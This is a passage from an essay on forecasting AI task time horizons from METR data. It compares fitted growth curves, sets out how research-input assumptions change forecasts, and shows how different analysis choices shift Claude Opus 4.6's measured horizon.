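A forecaster can test whether a transfer is valid by fitting several curves and comparing their predictions at the date that matters. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's data, using a statistical model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. All four fit about equally well. Steady exponential growth reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 and a 125-year horizon in July 2032. A quadratic curve for the logarithm of the horizon reaches them in November 2027 and December 2029, while a curve with a ceiling almost never reaches either.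 The author also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data barely changed the initial estimate of that date.

These curves all assume that the horizon depends only on the date. For a transfer, the forecaster also has to vary the difficulty curve. Suppose the horizon has been doubling every 88.6 days and difficulty is a power of the horizon. The table shows three histories of research input that reproduce this trend exactly, along with the horizon one year after it reaches 320 minutes.

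| Research input in the past | Old pattern of input continues | Input stops growing | Input doubles at once, then grows as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 93 hours | 93 hours | 1,610 hours |
| Doubled every year | 93 | 47 | 490 |
| Doubled every six months | 93 | 32 | 290 |

The forecasts are identical if research continues as before. They differ by a factor of three if input stops growing, and by a factor of more than five if it suddenly doubles. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the first column alone is a poor test of a transfer.

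A small spread among forecasts is reassuring only if the forecaster has tried curves with different assumptions about how difficulty changes. Ten curves that all assume steady difficulty would give similar answers. Independent records of research input can narrow the range by showing which assumption is closest to the truth, although difficulty may still change at higher levels.

### Which early observation would separate them?

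An observation is useful if the forecasts for it differ by more than the measurement error, early enough for someone to act on it. The fastest and slowest of METR's three trends differ by a factor of two after 161 days. But the fastest reaches 16 hours, the limit of METR's reliable range, after only 140 days, when the slowest is at 8.7 hours. The gap at that point is still slightly smaller than METR's historical error of about a factor of two. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) adds that comparisons between models are slightly more precise, because the models' results are correlated.

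Claude Opus 4.6 arrived about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. Starting from 320 minutes, the three trends predicted 6.9, 7.9 and 9.4 hours by then. Its measured horizon depends on the analysis:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Before the March correction | 14.5 hours |
| After the correction | 12.0 |
| Corrected, counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 |
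| Corrected, with task lengths adjusted for noise | 7.6 |
| Corrected, using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 |
| Private tasks, with lengths adjusted for noise | 5.3 |

In the third row, giving the model better results surprisingly lowers its horizon by a quarter. This happens because occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted success curve shallower, which extends it further into long tasks. In the fifth row, the drop comes almost entirely from a handful of public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, so METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter. METR notes that the alternatives it tried mostly stay within its very wide intervals. Some of these choices would also move the starting value for Opus 4.5, though usually by less. Still, depending on the choices made, the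 same attempts could support the slowest of the three trends or a pace faster than any of them.

Mythos Preview's time horizon of 16 hours or more looks closer to the fastest trend, but is at the limit of what METR can measure. Todd cautions in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the early 2026 jump on agentic tasks is a single data point. An unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute might have caused it.

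The longer tasks in METR's November update could extend the measurable range. To connect the old and new trends, METR would need to run some of the same models on both the old and new tasks, as it did in January. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their plans once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. If that means an 80-hour horizon, the fastest trend reaches it in less than a year and the slowest in just over two. The date AI reaches this milestone would clearly distinguish the trends, but perhaps too late to help much with planning.

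Identifying the cause of the acceleration would require tracking research inputs as well as scores. If reinforcement learning caused it by growing from a small base, progress should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that this will happen in 2026 or 2027. If AI's contribution to research is now the main cause, progress could keep accelerating even after that share levels off.

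METR found in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly with help from AI, which is evidence that progress there will keep accelerating. But according to Globaia, a website that summarises the assessment, the benchmark trend uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index and includes unreleased models. Globaia also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between improving its models and making them safe. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the extra progress came from AI's help and how much from shifting compute towards improving models.
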